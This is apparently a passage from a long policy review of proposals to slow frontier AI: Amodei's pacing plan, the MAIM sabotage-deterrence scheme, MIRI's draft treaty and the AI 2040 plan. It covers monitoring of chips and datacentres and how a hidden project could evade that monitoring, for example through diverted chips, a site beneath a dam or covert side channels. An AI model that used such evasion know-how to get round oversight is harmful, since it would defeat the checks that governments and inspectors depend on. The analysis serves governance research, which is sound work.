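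Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned from voluntary steps to legislation and proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models. The government could block a release or stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it privately.

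The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei wants it to prevent AI from building its own successors without people understanding or taking part. He doesn't want to ban the small research tasks companies already use AI for, such as writing code to filter data. Under the limit, a company that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

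Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capabilities research. It can still use the model for alignment research, so safety researchers could have the company's best model before capabilities researchers do. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests investors did not expect these measures to cost the company much.

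Forecasters soon estimated how much time the measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Measure | Source | What it delays | Estimated delay |
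|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Lifland | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | Lifland | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
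| Wait of 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because each new model starts another. But it is much shorter than all the waiting periods combined, because companies keep doing research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

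The delay to pretraining gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even a gain a few times larger would be small. The 14-day wait should gain more if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland values it as practice for longer waits.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants. If alignment takes researchers five years on average, as in the middle case of the earlier model, they would have a 7% chance of solving it within 126 days and a 33% chance within two years. With a six-month lead, the United States could delay for 126 days and stay ahead, but it could not do so with a two-year delay unless China slowed down too.

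The agency could reduce this shortfall by lengthening the wait. Amodei's fifth element could also reduce it, by having the government block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland doubts this would work well at present, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about whether a model is safe. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow them even when people disagreed about how dangerous a model was.

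### Whether Amodei would support a pause

In the November essay, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. He still opposed an American pause without China.

These positions are compatible if the November remark is about pausing under current conditions. One reason he gave then was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which would no longer apply if China had verifiably stopped. The December condition also matches what the Anthropic Institute wrote in June. But his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, would apply just as much to a freeze that China joined. He would probably accept such a freeze without being eager for one, and want it to be temporary.

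Amodei's support also commits him to little for now. Singer describes the science of verification as nascent, and without it nobody could show the condition had been met. Someone who wants a freeze can still use the offer, because Amodei would find it awkward to oppose a workable inspection system or a treaty that relied on one.

### Objections from people who want to keep the lead

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because if everyone slows down equally, the leading company keeps its lead, and Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

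Some critics of big technology companies share it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The details of the plan count against the simplest form of the charge. The waiting period would apply to companies with the most capable new models, so it would restrict Anthropic before it restricted a small competitor. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the new rules would not by itself exempt companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) supports him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he disagrees with much of the essay. The antitrust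 exemption deserves more suspicion, because companies allowed to meet and agree to slow their research could also use those meetings to limit competition. A government could reduce that danger by setting the limits on research itself.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, prioritises extending America's lead over China to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. Its programme, which appears in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also includes faster work on verification and diplomacy that would make cooperation possible later. This suggests a practical doubt about pacing, which uses up the lead that the Institute wants to lengthen. If America slows before it can verify what China is doing, it may have less leverage when talks begin. But neither a longer lead nor better verification tools would commit the companies to slowing down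 eventually.

### Objections from people who want to stop

For people who want a halt, slowing down while keeping a lead is still racing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, Häggström wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h when he should stop the car. After the 14-day commitment, Häggström raised the 50 to 85.

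Mowshowitz directs the same objection at Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei describes the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest. But he admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this means Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He also thinks even the best safety practices are far from good enough.

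Karpf is more worried about enforcement. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR cannot punish Anthropic. The November plan would partly address this by requiring evaluators and letting the government block models. Until Congress passes something like it, an evaluator who finds a problem can report it but can't make the company stop.

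The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, even with AI helping on safety research. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. He then wants America to try very hard to negotiate.

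An early pause might make an American offer more believable, but it would start using up the lead before anyone knew whether China would respond. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland too would try to slow down within a lead, by resuming development as slowly as America could without losing while trying to slow China down.

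## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

A country that is losing the race can try to catch up, sign a treaty, or sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to sabotage rivals that pull ahead, and want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

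*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no country will win outright and that there will be no treaty at first. It argues that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check who had stopped. It also expects a race to fail, since no great power would let a rival win without trying to stop it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

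"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project.

If America built superintelligence and lost control of it, China would be in as much danger as America, and if America kept control, it could dominate China. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project even if it has no idea whether alignment will work, and America would have the same reason if China were ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think both countries already face this threat, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, and they recommend keeping it that way.

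The threats escalate in steps:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking researchers' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power supplies, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking datacentres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many datacentres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

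Training runs often go wrong on their own, so covert sabotage is easy to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Both sides should know these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Large datacentres should be built far from cities, as missile silos were. Inspectors could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and AI systems might one day carry out the inspections without revealing a company's secrets.

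Neither side should fortify its datacentres. This follows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might attack. Burying a huge datacentre would also take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

### The case against a national project

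This is why Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Such a project would be easy to spot, and many of its best researchers would be Chinese citizens. They expect China to attack before America could make Aschenbrenner's offer.

In their diagram of how such a project could end, America gets what it wants on only one path. On that path, China leaves the project alone, America finishes first, its researchers keep control, and the AI produces a decisive weapon. If each step had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Most of the other paths end in a dangerous escalation or in human extinction.

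The standoff is supposed to be temporary. A government that wants to keep developing AI has a reason to admit inspectors, since a rival that can see a project is harmless doesn't need to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would help enforce a later agreement, because each side could disable a project that broke the rules. Eventually the powers might build superintelligence together, slowly, under joint supervision and with a plan for sharing the benefits.

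### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for it. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of mounting the strike. Striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

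If an attacker would lose 100 from retaliation and 1 from the strike itself, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile once victory is worth about 12. If the chance is only 10%, victory has to be worth 910. Submarines help to keep the peace by keeping the chance of a successful strike low.

A country that loses the race to an aligned superintelligence may have no way to retaliate, so it has to act before the leader finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference from Cold War deterrence and compare their scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making striking first the method of enforcement, when peace had lasted because neither superpower could gain by doing so.

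Sabotage is also a weaker threat than retaliation. A nuclear aggressor could lose its cities, but a country that suffers sabotage may lose only its AI project. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had pointed out that it would lose the project anyway by giving up. Suppose the project costs C, success is worth V and sabotage works with probability q. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − q)V is more than C, so sabotage deters only if

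q > 1 − C/V.

If superintelligence is worth 100 times the cost of the project, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time to deter a country from trying to build it. A lower success rate might deter cautious leaders. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that the threat would probably have to include attacks on unrelated targets, which would make it much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would help even if a determined country raced anyway. The country would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended. This would be useful, but it would slow a bid for superintelligence rather than prevent one.

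### A line that rivals can see

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a project worth sabotaging is an "intelligence recursion", their name for recursive self-improvement by a large population of AI systems. MIRI objects that developers approach this point gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. For example, Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and it is hard to say what percentage should have led China to intervene. A rival also can't easily ban only AI research ability, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

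Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, while automated research could happen quietly inside a company's datacentre, on the chips it uses to serve customers.

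In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold examines what spies could learn about a rival's AI progress. Chips and datacentres are the easiest things to watch, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could attack a stockpile of chips that turned out to be for a national cloud service, or miss a real breakthrough and lose everything. Spying is itself dangerous, because the secrets that show how far a rival has got also help the spying country catch up.

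Events since then support Arnold. Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed differed by six months, even though anyone could download it, and a secret model would be harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their scheme. They are right, but under their scheme governments would launch attacks based on judgments that could be wrong.

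### Time to respond

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster, a year would bring a decade's worth. In the two months a rival might take to confirm what was happening and choose a response, AI would advance as much as it previously did in 20 months.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. MIRI notes that others think it could happen too fast for anyone to respond. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, points out that very slow progress would also undermine MAIM, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM works best if the recursion takes months to years, which Delaney thinks is likely.

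### Whether sabotage would work

Damaging a datacentre is much easier than ending a research programme. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from one made before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. A few games are weak evidence, but their results are consistent with the Stuxnet case. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons.

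Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed the industry is to sabotage, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in sites that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. The critics also expect a delay of roughly that length, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The delay would help a lot if the governments used it to negotiate, but very little if whoever was ahead used it to spread their chips across hidden sites.

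Some critics would encourage the leading country to protect its AI projects against sabotage. Mazarr wants America to disperse and defend its datacentres, improve its intelligence-gathering, keep investing in AI and promise not to attack China's projects. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that a rival never faces a single moment when it must act. If he is wrong, strong defences could make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences keep out hackers and saboteurs, a rival will have only missiles left to threaten with.

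People who worry about the same race therefore disagree about security. Aschenbrenner wants American companies to keep out even the best Chinese spies, as do Harris and Harris. Delaney says that people who prefer the standoff should oppose the highest level of security, because it would hide projects from rivals and leave those rivals with only violent ways to stop one.

### The risk of preventive war

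Fear of a rival's future power has tempted countries to attack before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack happened. Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to provoke such an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

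The saboteur has to fear retaliation too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja are more worried about countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, which might choose war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

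Each side could also attack because it expected the other to, a situation Mazarr and his RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country close to superintelligence would know that its rival had a reason to strike, and might strike first to protect its project.

Delaney breaks the scheme into three claims and estimates each:

1. There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence.
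2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks.
3. If it did, there is a 60% chance that America would back down.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the scheme works as a forecast. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and America refuses to back down. That might not end in nuclear war, but it is a large risk to run for a 25% chance of success. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and they aren't independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected America to fight.

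Patell and Guest suggest reducing China's motive instead. America could try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. China would find such promises as hard to trust as Aschenbrenner's offer, and future American leaders might not keep them. But China wouldn't have to believe them completely. It would also be unsure whether AI could give America the power to threaten its survival, so a little reassurance might be enough to persuade it that war is the bigger risk.

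### What the scheme assumes about alignment

Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of a recursion that ran at full speed with today's safeguards. They are more hopeful about a slow one under international supervision. The scheme therefore makes most sense if alignment is too hard to solve in a race but possible with more time.

In the earlier model of alignment, the acceptable risk of war depends on how long alignment takes. Suppose America has a six-month lead, and the standoff either leads to war or adds ten years for alignment. Suppose also that war is no better than extinction, racing carries no risk of war, and a future shared with China is worth four-fifths of one led by America. If alignment takes five years on average, the standoff is better than racing as long as the chance of war is below 86%. If it takes six months, the limit is 21%.

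These limits may overstate what the standoff would achieve, because sabotage might gain much less than ten years. Sabotage could also make AI less safe, because corrupted training or the backdoors that worried Harris and Harris could cause a loss of control.

MIRI is more pessimistic about alignment and wants governments to act much earlier, when a country makes too many advanced chips or gathers too much compute in one place, rather than waiting for AI to automate research. Rivals could see this more easily and would have longer to respond. The earlier threshold would delay many of AI's benefits, and both governments would have to accept limits on an industry long before it had built anything that could threaten them.

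## What a global agreement would contain and how it would be checked

MIRI, which favours early limits, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would instead let AI improve slowly and in public until about 2040. Both plans start with America and China. Both also rely on chips being easier to count than ideas, since frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones.

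### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Training a new model could use at most a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train R1. Companies could keep selling access to models they had already trained, but any further training run on one of them could use at most 10²³ FLOP.

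Owners would have to use a monitored facility for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A private cluster of 16 H100s could still get around the approval rule by performing 10²² operations in a week or two. To break the ban, it would have to perform 10²⁴ operations, which would take two years at full speed and perhaps four at the speed of real training.

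The draft also restricts research, since better methods would let developers build stronger models with the same number of operations. A technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method in a monitored run as evidence of forbidden research. Safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

An Executive Council, at first just America and China, would oversee the technical body and approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The council's decisions would require consensus, so unless inspections are exempt, either country could block one on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies.

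A country that suspected cheating would start with the treaty's dispute process, diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the suspected project by other means. Under the draft, members would assume that anyone who broke its limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so accusers wouldn't have to prove intent. Countries outside the treaty could not get AI chips or the equipment to make them.

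Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as past arms control did, and adding stricter ones as political support grows. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require several years of successful alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence.

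They admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, expose some secrets to inspectors and give up America's technological lead. America would keep its existing models but could no longer use its advantage in chips to train better ones. The treaty would leave the chips in place, so a country that quit openly could soon begin a huge training run. If the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, that country might have to spend a decade rebuilding them first, but dismantling them would also end the use of today's AI.

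Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before AI could do much of that work itself, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. Their draft's assumption that there is still time to do this is already doubtful, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. A treaty signed today would probably need those more intrusive controls.

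### AI 2040's plan

The AI Futures Project's main objection to a long halt is that treaties don't last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's example, the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after about thirty years. If a halt might collapse within a decade or two, it makes sense to use the time to solve alignment with the help of better AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, gives the clearest account of the steps. With details from the summary, they are:

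1. America and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, declare where their existing chips are, and move them to licensed datacentres that the other side can inspect.
2. All training of new models stops while governments negotiate. Existing models keep running.
3. Training resumes, but frontier companies must publish their algorithms and let others see what their research datacentres are doing. They keep the finished weights secret.
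4. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside secure datacentres.
6. If alignment is solved by about 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, then allow superintelligence. If not, the pause continues.

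Other countries join in return for access to the AI, datacentres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Each government regulates its own companies. Countries would ban a training practice if it was, in the AI Futures Project's words, "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations", with votes weighted by bargaining power. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that agreements are supposed to limit how countries use their power over one another, and that this one mostly keeps them well informed while they use that power. The objection is serious because a government deciding whether to sign wouldn't know what it would later have to give up.

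The plan also allows the world's stock of chips to keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, all this compute would make the new race much faster and more dangerous than the old one. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the example of developers who were a year from superintelligence when the deal began in 2029 and might be only a month away if it failed in 2033.

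His answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. In case someone found a way around the codes, America would also build its new datacentres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, or force their operators to destroy the chips, without bombing anyone's homeland.

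This would make a collapse less dangerous if both countries were willing to use it. But as more of the economy came to depend on AI, a country that pressed the button would suffer more, because its rival would presumably press its own. A cheater might bet that nobody would press the button over an ambiguous violation. Kokotajlo wants pressing it to hurt the country that does so, so that neither country uses it in, say, a quarrel over tariffs.

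He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, which is a change from the order he originally proposed. The American rule might require companies to spend 80% of their compute on customers and only 20% on research and training. He guesses this rule would slow progress by 25–50%. His team puts the chance of something like the full plan happening at 5–20%, and he thinks that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

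### Finding the chips

TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors could count chips as they leave a few factories and follow them through sales records to their owners. This works well for future production but is much less reliable for chips that companies have already sold, resold or smuggled.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where many of these chips are. In that case it couldn't prove its good faith, and America would suspect it of hiding the chips.

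Location checks could help with newer chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key built into it. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This needs no visit and reveals only a rough location. But someone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere. An owner could also keep the chip offline, and inspectors would then know that they needed an explanation but not where the chip was.

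Satellites and electricity records can reveal undeclared sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so half a million of them would need 350 megawatts before counting cooling, and most of that power would turn into heat. A building that uses that much power and has its own substation is hard to disguise. But thermal images can't show whether the computers inside are training a model or serving customers, and a cheater could divide the chips among many ordinary-looking buildings connected by fast cables. Newer chips also do the same work with less power.

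### Seeing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Some methods rely on the fact that machines training a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's questions and answers are small. A device on the network cables could limit traffic enough to make large-scale training impractical, with little noticeable effect on customers.

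MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a secret connection that inspectors have failed to close. If the connection carried only five kilobits a second, moving the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. Inspectors could also wipe the machines' memory periodically, so that a cheater would lose any hidden work in progress.

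Another device could record random samples of the traffic. The inspecting country would rerun them on its own computer with the approved model and code. A mismatch would show that the datacentre had been running something else. This could confirm that a site was only using existing models, which is what AI 2040 needs during its first pause.

Chips could eventually do some of this monitoring themselves, but a rival would have to trust the country that designed them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* therefore proposes equipment that countries could add to existing datacentres. Cankaya also expects that checking only totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would not be enough. Modern post-training involves generating huge numbers of answers, so in those totals it can look like serving customers.

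None of these devices can detect anything at an undeclared site, and many don't exist yet in usable form. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. That work could begin before any treaty, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that such research would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security. Harack is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which governments would be very reluctant to let rivals examine.

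### Inspectors, spies and staff

Human inspectors can notice things a device isn't designed to detect. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that they work alongside company staff and question them, examine hardware by hand, and use AI agents to search company records for possible violations. This would make it very hard to carry out a large unapproved training run in a declared datacentre.

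Kokotajlo doesn't want to rely on a few government auditors. If they came once a month, a company could do what it liked between visits. Even permanent inspectors might believe a company that described dangerous training as harmless alignment research. He wants research logs published as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign experts can read them too. But a company could leave work out, so someone would have to check the logs against how the hardware was used.

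Intelligence agencies would look for what a country had not declared by intercepting messages, hacking networks and recruiting insiders. The agencies don't need the country's permission, which matters if its government can block inspections. But they often can't reveal how they know something, and suspicions they can't make public are weak grounds for sanctions.

A whistleblower could reveal both the location and the purpose of a secret site. A large project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk, and both plans would protect or encourage people who came forward. But people working on a secret military project in an authoritarian country would take an enormous risk by talking, and AI agents could reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

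Checking compliance can also conflict with protecting secrets. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, considers an agreement in which America and China must declare large training runs in advance. The more information one side gets to check the other's declaration, the more military and commercial secrets it may learn. Hiding those secrets leaves doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI analysis makes the problem worse because it helps inspectors infer things they weren't supposed to learn.

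Friedman therefore disputes the AI Futures Project's description of its deal as "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence. He adds that verification can't give either country a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

### Hiding a datacentre under a dam

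The AI Futures Project worked through an example in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station, which can supply the site without a suspicious new grid connection. China starts diverting chips a year before the deal so that they never appear in its declaration.

A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a competent effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without America getting unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. In the scenario's example, the site has about 500,000, when the world has about 200 million.

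Running at half speed, 500,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit on training runs, 10²⁴ operations, in just over an hour. The limit would therefore do little to constrain a secret project unless someone found the site. But a project that broke the limit could still be far from building superintelligence. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes an estimate that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

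The more strongly research speed depends on compute, the more this slows the cheater. Suppose speed is proportional to compute raised to the power a, and spies have a 20% chance of finding the site each year. The table shows how long the site would need to do research that, before the deal, a leading company could have done in one year.

| a | Time the hidden site needs | Chance of staying hidden that long |
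|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 29% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 years | 59% |

The AI Futures Project thinks it would take the site more than a decade to reach rapid recursive self-improvement. By then, the legal projects are supposed to have solved alignment. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a tiny hidden project to succeed quickly should be even more worried about the present race. According to the middle row of the table, if the site needed two years, a leading company with 30 times as much compute would need less than five months.

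That is a good reply to someone who mainly fears loss of control, but it is less persuasive to someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory, because America would probably win the five-month race and might lose to the two-year secret project. To persuade the second person, the deal has to make the secret project likely to fail. Keeping the legal projects ahead helps, since China would gain little by secretly reaching a level that everyone already had.

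The calculation also assumes that the hidden researchers don't find or steal better methods. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same work to a third each year, the researchers would make up a 30-fold shortage in about three years. They would also begin with whatever models and research China had when the deal started. One of the plan's developers says secret projects become much more worrying if governments wait until AI is speeding up AI research.

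### When better algorithms need fewer chips

MIRI thinks counting chips is not enough because it assumes, as Aschenbrenner does, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a single H100 could match what a cluster of 16 can do today after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to examine home computers. A single discovery can also make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

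Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Intelligence agencies could watch for experts who disappeared from public life, and inspectors could interview the rest. But researchers can come up with ideas without using any compute, and may be able to test them on clusters too small to require registration. AI agents make the ban harder to enforce, because a few people with a good model might soon do the work of a large team.

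AI 2040 instead restricts dangerous advances in algorithms and gets more of its progress from extra chips, since ideas, unlike a million chips, can leak to a hidden project. It also calls for publishing research, which would help cheaters as well as honest scientists. The plan's defenders reply that a cheater would still lack compute, and that inspectors would notice anyone using the best legal models for secret AI research. Such monitoring is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep customers' conversations private. The AI 2040 project hopes that software can check for forbidden uses without showing anyone the conversations, but someone would have to decide what the software looks for.

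Neither plan can prevent algorithmic progress forever. AI 2040 therefore aims to finish within a decade or two, while MIRI's treaty would depend on its research ban working until alignment was solved.

### Would enforcement make governments too powerful?

Some people who take AI risk seriously think controls this strict could cause a different catastrophe. They point out that governments can monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, whereas AI chips are general-purpose and their dangerous uses look much like ordinary ones. An authority that could monitor and stop most of the world's AI would have extraordinary power. If the wrong people gained control of it while democracies were already weakening, it might help make authoritarian rule permanent.

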